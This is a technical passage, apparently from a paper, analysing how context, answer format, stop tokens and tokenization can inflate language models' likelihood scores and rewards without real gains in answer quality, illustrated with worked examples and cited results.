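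A change in the probability of stopping can change the length of a model's output without changing how the model ranks all other tokens. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) describes a program that raises only the logits of tokens that end the output, with a larger increase later in the output and when the next token is uncertain. If the program always picks the most likely token, it picks either the same token as before or a stop token, so the new output is an opening of the original one followed by a stop token. The program does this by editing the logits directly, and a real context would rarely affect only the stop tokens.

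### Outputs that never end

The proof counts endless outputs as one more outcome because some models give them part of the total probability.

Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give an example with two symbols. As long as the output consists only of "a", the model writes another "a" with a probability of 0.7, stops with 0.1 and writes "b" with the remaining 0.2. After a "b" it writes "b" forever. The finite outputs are the runs of "a", and their probabilities add up to

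0.1 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …) = 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/3

The other two thirds of the probability goes to endless outputs. Now suppose a context makes the model stop whenever it would have written "b". The stopping probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and every finite answer the model could give becomes three times as likely, with all the extra probability coming from endless outputs. No context could raise all of these answers by a larger factor, because their baseline probabilities add up to 1/3 and the total can't exceed 1.

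Leakage can occur even if the model always has some chance of stopping. In another example from Du and colleagues, the stopping probability at step t is 1/(eᵗ + 1), counting steps from zero. It shrinks so fast that finite outputs have a total probability of only about 0.702. A model has no leakage exactly when its chance of stopping at each step, given that the output has not stopped before, reaches 1 at some step or adds up to infinity over all steps. A stopping probability of 1/(t + 1) meets this condition, although it also shrinks towards zero.

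Du and colleagues prove that a Transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models, never leaks if it has a fixed number of layers. Its internal values stay within fixed bounds however long the text gets, so the probability of the end-of-sequence token never falls below some positive minimum. The sum of these probabilities over endless steps is therefore infinite, which satisfies the rule.

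The theorem does not specify how small the minimum is, and it assumes that the program samples tokens from the model's full probabilities. A program that always picks the most likely token may never pick the end-of-sequence token. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. All of them got stuck repeating the same text when the program strongly favored the most likely tokens, and one small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, did so in 30% of its responses when the program always chose the most likely token. As the text repeats, the model also assigns a higher probability to further repetition.

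Outputs cut off at a maximum length have the same effect as endless ones, as we can see by reversing the two-symbol example. Suppose a context raises the stopping probability from 0.1 to 0.5, and the program cuts off any output that has not ended after two symbols. Every complete answer within the limit becomes more likely: the empty answer goes from 0.1 to 0.5, each one-symbol answer from 0.045 to 0.125, and each two-symbol answer from 0.020 to 0.031. The probability of a cut-off output falls from 0.729 to 0.125.

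*&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) reports an answer that ran on too long. On a geometry problem, the model R1-Distill-14B finished its marked reasoning and started its answer, but reached the limit of 8,192 tokens without putting a final answer in the required box. With an intervention called EAB, it gave the correct answer, 116, in 24 tokens. On some other problems, the intervention instead lengthened the answering phase until it reached the limit.

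### Closing tags

Many training methods ask the model to put its answer between an opening and a closing tag, or inside a box command that ends with a brace. The closing tag can serve the same purpose as the end-of-sequence token. If no answer contains the closing tag, then "4" followed by the tag is not an opening of "42" followed by the tag, so the proposition applies. A closing brace also works, even for answers that contain braces, such as a fraction in mathematical notation, as long as those braces come in matched pairs.

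The tag does this only if its probability is part of the score. Zhou and colleagues justify their reward by showing that the probability of the reference answer equals the expected reward from sampling an answer and checking for an exact match. That expectation is a sum over whole answers, so the score must include the answer's ending. Kwiatkowski and colleagues stop generation at the closing tag, but their formulas have no separate term for it, and the formula in *GeneralThinker* has none for the closing brace. In both cases, the score covers the ending only if the program counts the tag or brace as one of the reference answer's tokens.

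Leaving out the closing tag can change the reward a lot. Suppose the reference answer is "4", and after some reasoning the model gives "4" a probability of 0.9. After "4", it writes "2" 95% of the time and closes the answer 5% of the time. Without the closing tag, the reward is 0.9, although the model would answer exactly "4" only 4.5% of the time. Reasoning that led the model firmly to the wrong answer, "42", would earn nearly the full reward.

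Leaving the end-of-sequence token out of the score also brings back the exception for answers that are openings of other answers. Reasoning that ends with a promise of a long, detailed answer makes the model less likely to end the answer after a few tokens. This can raise the score of every long reference answer, and the score would not reflect that the model had become less likely to stop where the reference answer stops.

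For short answers in a strict format, the practical effect may be small. If the model ends the answer "42" with probability 0.99, the missing term is only 0.01 nats, and a context that made the ending more certain could add no more than that. The term is larger for prose, where the model could add another sentence at almost any point.

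## Answer format: probability taken from text that is not an answer

The proof also requires the probabilities of the listed answers to sum to one, and they rarely do. The four choices in a test, or the reference answer to a question, leave out nearly everything the model could write. How much probability falls outside the list depends heavily on the format the model tends to reply in.

### Where the rest of the probability is

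Some of a model's probability goes to introductory words instead of answers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked small open models for a random whole number, told them to reply with only the number, and added up the probabilities of the valid complete answers, counting a newline as an ending. Qwen3-0.6B gave "Sure" a probability of 0.407 as the first token, "Let" 0.192 and "I" 0.071. For numbers from 1 to 30, the thirty valid answers had a total probability of only 0.211. Ansari had turned off the model's reasoning for this test. With reasoning on, which is the default, the marker that opens the reasoning had a probability of 0.99965, and the numbers had a total of about six in a quadrillion.

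Larger models can be just as lopsided. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gives its most likely first token a probability of 0.995. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, replies forced to start with a less likely token were correct nearly as often. Answers that begin with any other token share the remaining 0.005, so by the 1/m limit, a context that takes the model past its usual opening could make all of them at least 200 times as likely.

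Newlines, spaces, restatements of the question and other wordings of the answers also take probability from the listed answers. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC", which can mean the same thing but compete for the same finite total of probability. If the right answer is listed only as "computer", "PC" takes probability from it, and a wrong choice may score higher.

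Wiegreffe and colleagues illustrate this with the "whirlpool bath" question from earlier. The second column below gives made-up probabilities for a model that sees only the question. The third column is based on their probabilities for the two choices when a context steers the model towards the listed wording.

| Output | Question only | Choices listed too |
|---|---|---|
| "whirlpool bath" | 0.10 | 0.55 |
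| "bath" or "bathtub" | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| "puddle" | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Everything else | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Given only the question, the model assigns more probability to some kind of bath, by 0.45 to 0.15, but a program that compares the two answer choices picks "puddle". When the context lists the choices, both become more likely, including the wrong one, and the program picks "whirlpool bath".

As before, synonyms cannot change the program's pick if the probability outside the list is smaller than the first choice's lead over the second. This condition holds in the third column but not in the second, where the lead is only 0.05 and the probability outside the list is 0.75.

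### Splitting a gain into two parts

An answer's probability is the mass on the answer set multiplied by the answer's share of that mass. Let m and M again be the mass without and with the context, and let s(y) and s′(y) be the share of answer y in each case. The gain then splits into two terms:

gain(y) = log(M/m) + log(s′(y)/s(y))

The term log(M/m) is the same for every answer on the list. The other term cannot be positive for all of them, because the shares add up to one. So one context can raise the probability of every listed answer, but it cannot raise every answer's share.

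In the bath example, the mass rises from 0.25 to 0.90, which adds 1.28 nats to the log-probability of each choice. The share of "whirlpool bath" rises from 0.40 to 0.61, which adds another 0.42 nats. The share of "puddle" falls from 0.60 to 0.39, which subtracts 0.43 nats, but both choices still gain overall. A context that only specified the answer format would leave the shares unchanged and give every listed answer the same gain.

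### Showing the choices and showing the question

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much a list of choices and a question each contribute. Three of their six models, OPT 30B, GPT-3 curie and GPT-3 davinci, were trained only to predict the next token. The other three, davinci-instruct-beta, FLAN-T5-XXL and text-davinci-003, had further training, mostly to follow instructions. They tested the models on 1,140 questions from MMLU with four choices each, 500 elementary science questions from OpenbookQA, also with four, and 500 questions from CommonsenseQA with five.

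Each question appeared in three formats. The first gave the question alone, and the second added the choices as running text, followed by "The correct answer is:". In both, the program scored the full wording of each choice. The third put the choices on separate lines with letters, and the program scored only the letters. The prompts also contained zero to eight worked examples. The table gives the results for MMLU with one example, where guessing would score 25%.

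| Model | Question alone: mass | Accuracy | Choices as text: mass | Accuracy | Lettered choices: mass | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 2.5% | 33.9% | 71.4% | 30.8% | 97.9% | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 curie | 2.6% | 34.2% | 57.9% | 31.2% | 98.5% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 4.4% | 38.5% | 80.1% | 38.1% | 98.7% | 41.2% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 3.4% | 38.1% | 85.2% | 38.6% | 97.6% | 40.1% |
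| FLAN-T5-XXL | 3.4% | 34.2% | 92.9% | 52.9% | 99.4% | 54.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.9% | 47.5% | 95.0% | 64.4% | 99.9% | 65.3% |

With the question alone, the listed choices had less than 5% of the probability in every model. Adding the choices as text raised their share 28-fold for OPT 30B, to 71.4%, but its accuracy fell by three points. FLAN-T5-XXL had a similar increase in probability, and its accuracy rose by almost 19 points. The lettered format raised the probability further, but it also changed which strings were scored, so it doesn't show a gain for the same strings.

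OPT 30B did worst when answering with letters. It put nearly all its probability on the four letters, but its choice among them was little better than a guess. Synonyms can't explain this, because with eight examples in the prompt, the probability outside the list was smaller than the top choice's lead on 88.6% of the questions. No synonym could have changed the pick on those questions, and accuracy was only 25.9%. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that a bare question may suit such models because it is closest to the ordinary text they learned to continue. A lettered list makes it obvious that a letter comes next, but the model also has to connect each letter with its choice.

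When the prompt was just "?", with no question or worked examples, the MMLU choices had a mass of about 0%. Showing the list of choices without the question raised the mass to 67.23% on average, and accuracy rose from 24.17% to 30.1%. Adding the question then raised the mass by only 2.97 points on average, but raised accuracy by 11.88 points. In the formula, the list of choices mostly changed M, and the question mostly changed the shares.

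### Format in current models

Those models are long out of date, but the effect persists in current ones. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, gave recent models 2,352 decisions with lettered options. They presented the decisions first in each model's chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's turns from the model's, and then as the same text without the markers, followed by "Answer:". The score in the table measures accuracy on a scale where guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100.

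| Model | Mass on the letters, plain text | Mass, chat template | Score, plain text | Score, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 69.6% | 99.99% | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 74.4% | 99.5% | 43.4 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.1% | 99.9% | 40.5 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B before chat training | 66.1% | 0.13% | 42.1 | 7.9 |

The chat template more than tripled the total probability of the answer letters for Qwen3.5-4B (a gain of 1.2 nats in log probability), and the score rose by 5.6 points. For Gemma 4 12B, that probability rose by only a third, but the score rose by 20.6 points. The increase in probability is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's choices improve.

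The model in the bottom row, the version of Gemma 4 31B without chat training, had never been trained on the chat markers. When the prompt used them, it put 99.9% of its probability on words that continue them, such as "thought" and "scratch". Switching to plain text raised the probability of the answer letters about 500-fold and made the model's choices far better.

Sometimes it is reasonable for a model to put probability outside the listed options. On seven questions whose options did not fit the situation described, Gemma 4 31B's most likely token was some spelling of "None". A context that moved this probability onto the option letters would make every option more likely, but it would also replace a sensible reply with a wrong one.

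### One fixed phrase before every answer

Besides wrapping the whole conversation in a chat template, researchers can start the model's reply with the same few words every time. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. The model saw a short note and a multiple-choice question, and had to forecast how many of 100 readers with only the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. But the quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and several models began by answering the quoted question instead.

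On a typical question, Qwen3-4B gave the five permitted numbers a total probability of about 3 in a quadrillion. When Guo and colleagues started its reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the typical total rose to 0.9994, a gain of 33.5 nats for the numbers as a group. The phrase was the same for every question, and it raised the median total from below one half to above it in all nine models they tested. In two of these, Mistral and Falcon, much of the missing probability had been on a space or a newline, because their chat templates leave out the space before the reply.

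Guo and colleagues then compared the forecasts with the answers that one reader, the same model given only the note, gave on 240 passages. They used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen passage with a correct answer gets a higher forecast than one with a wrong answer. Random forecasts would average 0.5. The phrase raised the average AUC of three Qwen3 models from 0.493 to 0.615, but the squared error of the forecasts was still slightly higher than if the models had always forecast 50%.

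Deleting the instruction from the quoted question also moved nearly all the probability onto the five numbers in these three Qwen3 models. But across these models and a Llama model, the forecasts' AUC was on average 0.049 lower after the deletion than with the phrase. Two contexts can put the same total probability on the possible answers and still rank those answers differently.

A phrase can also shift probability to the valid answers while barely changing their ranking. When Ansari asked Gemma 2 2B for a number from 1 to 30, the valid answers had a total probability of 0.002. Starting the reply with "Answer:" raised this to 0.026, about 13 times as much. The most likely answer, 17, had 36% of the valid total in both cases. Someone who scored only the answer "17" would see a large gain, but almost all of it would come from the format.

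The same phrase failed with Mistral-7B-Instruct, for a reason described in the previous section. When the possible answers were the numbers from 1 to 5, the model gave "3" a probability of 0.797 as the next token, but it almost never ended its reply there. The five complete answers together had a probability below 0.00005. Scoring only the start of the reply would have made the format appear to work.

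Format text can still improve a model's answers. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) started every reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". They tested eight models on 14 multiple-choice tests, and each model's average accuracy rose by 1.8 to 25.9 points. Their program compared only the option letters, so an equal gain for every letter would not have changed the selected answers, and the phrase must have changed the letters' probabilities relative to one another.

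Part of the reason is that a letter at the start of a reply may not be an answer. A reply that starts with "A" may continue "A possible answer could be C". The phrase makes such a continuation unlikely, so the probability of "A" becomes a better measure of how strongly the model favours option A. With the phrase, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. But on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, the older Gemma-7B's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.3%.

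Format affects likelihood margins as well as the total probability of the answers. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) found that the margins of two Qwen2.5 chat models were much larger with the chat template than with plain text. The order of the models didn't change, and each chat model stayed ahead of its version without chat training.

### Format gains from training

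Training can teach a model to use an expected format, which has much the same effect as a context that announces the format. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) separates this effect from other improvement by scoring the same outputs with two programs. Benchmark programs often look for the answer in a box command and give no credit for a right answer elsewhere. In one example, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 30.6 points according to such a program, but by 9.8 points according to a second program that applied one set of rules to the outputs from before and after training. The other 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported improvement, came from format.

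How much a likelihood-based reward can rise in this way depends on where scoring starts. If the program scores the reference answer straight after the model's reasoning, any text that leads the model to stop reasoning and state an answer will raise the score. If the program first inserts an opening tag or the start of a box command, the model is already at the point where an answer belongs. Polite introductions and further reasoning then have little probability left to lose, but synonyms and longer wordings still have some that can shift to the reference answer.

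### A damaged baseline

The largest gains from text without content come when the baseline is faulty. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found an extreme case while trying to run models on very long texts. As a model reads, it stores data about each token for use in later predictions. To save memory, a program can keep this data for only the most recent tokens.

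Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a book of about 65,000 tokens, with room in memory for 1,024. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of the text. A perplexity of 5 means the model did as well, on average, as if it had given each correct token a probability of one fifth.

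| Tokens in memory | Perplexity | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5158.07 | −8.55 |
| The book's first four and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 | −1.69 |
| Four line breaks and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 | −1.72 |

Four line breaks carry no information about the book, but they made its tokens about 920 times as likely on average, a gain of 6.8 nats per token. For a 20-token sentence, the gain is 137 nats.

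The attention mechanism causes this. To process each token, the network gives every token in memory a weight, and a softmax makes these weights add up to one even when few of the tokens are relevant. Xiao and colleagues found that the surplus weight goes to the first few tokens of the text, which they call attention sinks. This happens whatever those tokens are, and line breaks in the same positions absorb the surplus just as well. Xiao and colleagues' explanation is that every later token can attend to the first ones during training. If the program drops the sinks from memory, their weight moves to other tokens and distorts the predictions.

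This is consistent with the limit, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens still added up to one at every step. The damaged model must have spread much of its probability over tokens that did not fit the book, and the repair moved probability from those tokens to the book's own. The repair would presumably make almost any ordinary text more likely, including sensible answers to all kinds of questions, right or wrong.

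The size of such a gain depends on how badly the baseline was damaged. On a longer sample of books, restoring the first four tokens lowered the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 3359.95 to 9.59, a gain of 5.9 nats per token. Falcon-7B's perplexity was only 17.90 without those tokens, and restoring them lowered it to 12.12, a gain of 0.4 nats per token.

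## Tokenization: probability taken from other encodings of the same text

Different token sequences can spell the same text, so a language model spreads the probability of a single answer over several of them. Researchers usually score only one. A context that moves probability to that sequence from the others raises the score, even if the model is no more likely to write the answer.

### Several token sequences for one text

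*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary with the tokens "a", "b", "c", "ab", "ca" and "cab". These tokens can spell "cab" in four ways: as one token, as "ca" and "b", as "c" and "ab", or letter by letter. The number of ways grows exponentially with the length of the text. GPT-2's vocabulary can spell "Hello, world" in 78 ways.

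A tokenizer turns each text into just one of these sequences, called the canonical one, and the rest are called non-canonical. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and joins neighboring pieces in a fixed order of priority. This can produce unexpected splits. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although its vocabulary also contains "Th" and "ing".

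During training, a model sees only canonical sequences. But softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so non-canonical sequences keep some probability too. The probability that the model writes a text s is the sum over all token sequences t that spell it:

p(s | x) = Σ p(t | x)

Suppose the question is "What is another word for taxi?" The table gives made-up probabilities for the complete answer "cab", with and without a context.

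| Token sequence | Baseline | With the context |
|---|---|---|
| "cab" (canonical) | 0.30 | 0.390 |
| "ca", "b" | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| "c", "ab" | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| "c", "a", "b" | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Total for the text "cab" | 0.40 | 0.400 |

The model is exactly as likely to write "cab" as before, but a program that scores only the canonical token sequence reports a gain of 0.26 nats.

### The limit on such gains

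Let r be the canonical sequence's share of the text's total probability at baseline, and r′ its share with the context. The gain of the canonical sequence is then

gain = log(p(s | c, x) / p(s | x)) + log(r′/r)

The first term is the change in how likely the model is to write the text, and log(r′/r) is the part that comes from tokenization. Since r′ cannot exceed one, that part is at most −log r. For "cab", the canonical share r is 0.75, so the limit is 0.29 nats. If r were 0.999, the limit would be 0.001 nats.

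This kind of gain can happen for every text at once. The proof that no context can raise everything still holds for token sequences, because the non-canonical ones become less likely. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* uses Z for the combined probability of the canonical sequences, which is the chance that an output is canonical. If Z is below one, a context could raise the score of every text the model can write. By the 1/m limit, with m equal to Z, it could not multiply all these scores by more than 1/Z.

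Changing the model can raise the probability of every canonical sequence at once. One way is to generate outputs as usual, discard any that are non-canonical, and try again. This divides the probability of every canonical sequence by Z, the total probability the original model gives to canonical sequences, so each log-probability rises by −log Z nats. The ratio between the probabilities of any two canonical sequences stays the same.

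### How much probability goes to non-canonical sequences

Vieira and colleagues estimated Z for three GPT-2 models and three Llama models. Removing the non-canonical sequences raised the log-probability of every text by 0.8 to 2.0 bits, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average negative log-probability of a text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English, fell from 161.5 to 160.1 bits. This gain of about 0.97 nats implies that only about 38% of the model's outputs were canonical.

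This low figure applies to whole outputs, which can be hundreds of tokens long. A single non-canonical pair of neighboring tokens makes an entire output non-canonical, so Z should be much closer to one for short answers.

They also tested a method that takes less computation, which rules out non-canonical tokens at each step and gives their probability to the remaining options. The gain from this method varies from text to text. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was too small to see on the Penn Treebank but averaged 2.4 bits on WikiText. When they trained two GPT-2 models further on each dataset, building this rule into the model improved the scores by at most 0.3 bits, while the training improved them by tens of bits.

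How much a particular text can gain depends on its own canonical share. Chirkova and colleagues estimated this for GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model, by sampling alternative token sequences and weighting them by their probabilities. Counting all sequences usually improved the log-likelihood by less than 0.5%, and by 2% at most. For a text of 100 characters, the improvement ranged from about 0.06 nats for BLOOM on French to 2.1 nats for GPT-2 on Twitter posts.

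Rare words account for at least part of the difference. In Wikipedia articles, GPT-2's canonical share was above 0.999 for 90% of words, but below 0.5 for 0.7% of them, such as "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic". A context that contains such a word in its canonical form would probably raise the word's canonical share, because the model could copy the tokens. Listing the choices in a multiple-choice question might therefore help a little, in addition to the format effects described earlier.

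*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that summing the probabilities of all token sequences that encode a given text is #P-hard, which means that no fast exact method is known. In its tests, the canonical probability was practically equal to the estimated total, but sampling can miss some of the probability. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025), Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues compared a common sampling method with a guaranteed minimum, found by adding up the probabilities of distinct non-canonical sequences. For every model and dataset, the sampling estimate was below this minimum in more than half of the cases.

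Much of the non-canonical probability is on sequences that differ from the canonical one only by splitting one token in two. The non-canonical probability also carries information about the answer. When Pohl and colleagues chose answers by this probability alone, Gemma 3 27B got 81.1% of the science questions in the ARC test right, compared with 93.4% using the canonical sequences. On medical questions, Llama 2 13B did slightly better with the non-canonical probability, getting 39.0% right compared with 36.6%.

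The effect can be much larger for text with unusual formatting. WikiText puts spaces around punctuation and writes the hyphen in "guest-starring" as "@-@". For one passage about the actor Robert Boulter, GPT-2's canonical token sequence had 2.7% of the text's probability, and three other sequences were more likely. A context could raise this passage's canonical score by up to 3.6 nats without making the text more likely.

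In their companion paper on characters, Vieira and colleagues measured the first 4,000 bytes of WikiText's test set with Llama 3.1 8B. They got 0.66 bits per byte when they counted only the canonical token sequence, and 0.53 when they also counted the most likely alternatives. The difference is far larger than Chirkova and colleagues found, but it comes from one short sample of oddly formatted text. For a short answer in common words, counting alternative encodings probably adds only a small fraction of a nat to the log-likelihood.

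### The join between context and answer

A much larger effect can occur where the context meets the answer. Scoring programs often tokenize the two separately and then join the tokens. If the boundary falls inside what would normally be a single token, the joined sequence is non-canonical.

Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " one" and "one" are different tokens. Suppose a tokenizer treats numbers in the same way, with separate tokens for " 42" and "42". A program can then split the text "Answer: 42" in two ways:

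- The context ends with "Answer:" and the answer is " 42". The model sees "Answer" and ":" and has to predict " 42", just as in training.
- The context ends with "Answer: " and the answer is "42". The model sees "Answer", ":" and a separate space, and has to predict "42".

In training, a separate space token would rarely come before a number, because the tokenizer would have attached the space to the number. So after "Answer: ", which ends in a separate space token, the model gives a low probability to "42", "43", and every other answer that normally starts with an attached space.

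Vieira and colleagues show how large this loss can be. GPT-2 gives " one" a probability of 0.98 after "In the kingdom of the blind, the". If the input ends with an extra space, the probability of "one" is only 5 in 10 million, a loss of 14.5 nats. Then the model's most likely continuation is "ills of the world are seen".

The extra space should not have made "one" less likely. In terms of characters, the chain rule gives

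p("one" after the space) = p(" one") / p(" ")

The probability of the space is at most one, so the result should be at least 0.98. The loss comes entirely from how the program split the text into tokens.

A context that fixes the token boundary between the prompt and the answer then appears to make every answer more likely. For example, a line break after "Answer: " would put the answer at the start of a new line, where a number is normally tokenized without a leading space. The probabilities in the table are made up.

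| Next token | After "Answer: " | After "Answer: " and a line break | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| "42" | 0.0004 | 0.30 | 6.6 |
| "43" | 0.00004 | 0.03 | 6.6 |
| All other tokens | 0.99956 | 0.67 | −0.4 |

The line break makes both answers 750 times as likely, but "42" remains ten times as likely as "43". If the baseline had been "Answer:" followed by " 42", the line break might have made almost no difference.

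The effect of a trailing space depends on the tokenizer and the answer. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, gives an example where the Llama tokenizer splits " 3" into a space and a digit but keeps " A" as one token. With that tokenizer, a context that ends in a space should be harmless for a numerical answer but not for a letter.

Researchers disagree about whether the token scored in a multiple-choice test should include the space before the answer letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives the argument for each side. Scoring "A" without a space uses the same token as the list of choices, where each letter starts a new line, while scoring " A" follows the way the tokenizer would split the finished text. *OLMES* adds a space before each letter in the list, so that " A" is the right token in both the list and the answer.

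Token healing can repair many joins automatically. It removes the last token of the context and requires the next token to start with the removed characters. In the GPT-2 example, it removes the separate space, so the model can again generate " one".

Token healing removes only the last token of the prompt, which isn't always enough. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l", and the model continues it as "Hello, worlwide". Token healing removes the "l", but the most likely token that fits after " wor" is "l" again. Vieira and colleagues instead consider every token sequence that spells out "Hello, worl" and ends with the token that completes it, even if that token extends past the "l". Of these 36,608 sequences, the one made of "Hello", "," and " world" has 98.2% of the total probability, so a program can closely approximate the exact result by keeping only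 the few most likely sequences.

### How training methods protect the join

Methods that train a model on the likelihood of reference answers make this join whenever they replace the model's answer with the reference. A natural place to cut is just after the opening tag, "<answer>", but the tokenizer may combine the final ">" with the characters that follow, so the tokens at the cut can depend on the answer.

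Zhou and colleagues avoid this in VeriFree by ending the generated reasoning at "<answer", without the ">". The program then adds the rest of the tag and the reference answer. Standard vocabularies have no token "r>", so a token boundary always falls between those two characters. The researchers decided against a new special token for the tag because the model would not have seen it in its original training.

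They compared this with cutting the text after the full tag, using a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. The simpler cut made training unstable and lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They attribute this to the program partly training the model on token sequences that differed from the ones the model had generated, even though the text was the same.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026) solve the problem differently in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*. They place the same reasoning in two templates, one with the answer after it and one with the answer before it, and compare the probabilities of the reasoning's tokens in both. The reasoning must therefore be tokenized the same way in each template, although the surrounding text differs.

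To ensure this, the program tokenizes the opening and closing tags separately from the text around them. The model can still merge part of a tag with neighboring characters when it generates text, so the program searches for the tags in the text, not for particular tokens. It then converts the whole output to text and tokenizes it again, keeping the tags separate. The resulting tokens are consistent but may differ from the ones the model generated, which is the mismatch that Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid.

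A fixed tag just before the answer keeps the characters next to it the same, which also limits how much the model can gain by choosing how its reasoning ends. Without the tag, the model could earn a higher reward on every question by ending its reasoning with a line break or whatever else made the answer's first token more likely.

Neither method counts other token sequences for the reference answer, so a context could still raise the reward by shifting probability to the canonical sequence from the others. The possible gain is small in VeriFree, because Zhou and colleagues trained only on reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. If such an answer had six common words, each with a canonical share of 0.999, the gain would be at most about 0.006 nats.

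## Typical answers: gains on the kind of reference answer the model expects

The contexts in the last few sections made every answer on a list more likely. Benchmarks and training methods usually don't require this, because they score a model by the average log-likelihood of the reference answers. A context can raise this average while making some reference answers much less likely, as long as it favors the kind of answer that is common in the dataset.

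### The average gain

Let q(y) be the fraction of reference answers that are y. Let p₀(y) be the model's baseline probability for y, and p₁(y) its probability with the context. To compare q with the model's probabilities, we need the exact definition of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the KL divergence mentioned earlier:

KL(q, p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

The sum runs over all answers with q(y) above zero. The divergence is never negative, because log t is at most t − 1 for any positive t. Setting t = p(y)/q(y) gives −KL(q, p) ≤ Σ p(y) − Σ q(y), and the right side is at most 1 − 1 = 0.

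The average gain over the reference answers is

Σ q(y) [log p₁(y) − log p₀(y)]

Adding and subtracting Σ q(y) log q(y) turns this into a difference between two divergences:

average gain = KL(q, p₀) − KL(q, p₁)

The average gain is therefore positive exactly when the context brings the model's probabilities closer to the distribution of reference answers, as measured by KL divergence.

If the answers are sampled from the model's own baseline, then q equals p₀, the first divergence is zero, and the average gain is −KL(p₀, p₁), which is never positive. This holds even for a helpful context. In the earlier example, a context raised the probability of "42" from 0.36 to 0.684. If the probabilities of all other outputs shrank by the same factor, the average gain over answers sampled from the baseline is −0.22 nats. This gives a second proof that no context can raise the likelihood of every possible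 answer, since the average gain would then be positive.

If the answers come from a dataset with answer distribution q, the average gain can be positive but cannot exceed KL(q, p₀). A context reaches this limit when p₁ equals q. For a single question with one fixed reference answer y, q gives y a probability of one, so the limit is −log p₀(y), as before.

### Two common answers and a rare one

Suppose a dataset's reference answers are 45% A, 45% B and 10% C, and the model gives these same probabilities for every question. A context changes the probabilities as follows.

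| Answer | Share of references | Baseline | With the context | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| B | 45% | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| C | 10% | 0.05 | 0.01 | −1.61 |
| Everything else | 0% | 0.75 | 0.09 | −2.12 |

The average gain is 0.45 × 1.50 + 0.45 × 1.50 − 0.10 × 1.61 = 1.19 nats. The identity gives the same figure, since KL(q, p₀) is 1.42 and KL(q, p₁) is 0.23. But the context makes C five times less likely, so it lowers the likelihood of the reference answer on every question whose answer is C. Even if 48% of the reference answers were C and the rest were A or B, the average gain would still be slightly positive.

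The context does not help the model choose among the three answers either. It raises their combined probability from 0.25 to 0.91, which adds 1.29 nats to each answer's log-probability, more than the whole average gain. Changes in each answer's share of the combined probability lower the average gain by 0.10 nats, because the context leaves C with too small a share.

If the model assigns the same probabilities on every question, no context can gain more than 1.42 nats on average here. To exceed that, the model would have to favor A on the questions whose answer is A, and likewise for B and C. If it always gave the right answer a probability of one, the average gain would be 2.37 nats, which is 0.95 nats more than a context can gain by only making typical answers more likely.

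### How a context signals the kind of answer

Many ordinary contexts make one kind of answer more likely and other kinds less likely. An instruction to give a small whole number makes fractions, formulas and words less likely. A list of lettered options makes single letters more likely, and a mention of chemistry makes the names of elements more likely. If most reference answers are of the expected kind, the average likelihood of the reference answers rises. A reference answer of another kind, such as 4,096 where the model expects a small number, will probably become less likely.

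Worked examples are a particularly strong signal of the kind of answer expected. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the answers in such examples need to be right. They placed 16 examples before each question and replaced their labels with random ones from the same list. Across 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six models, each used in two ways, performance was only 0 to 5 points lower than with correct labels.

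Whether the labels came from the right list mattered more. Models that predicted the label directly scored 5 to 16 points lower with random English words as labels than with random labels from the list. Examples without labels worked about as well as no examples, or worse.

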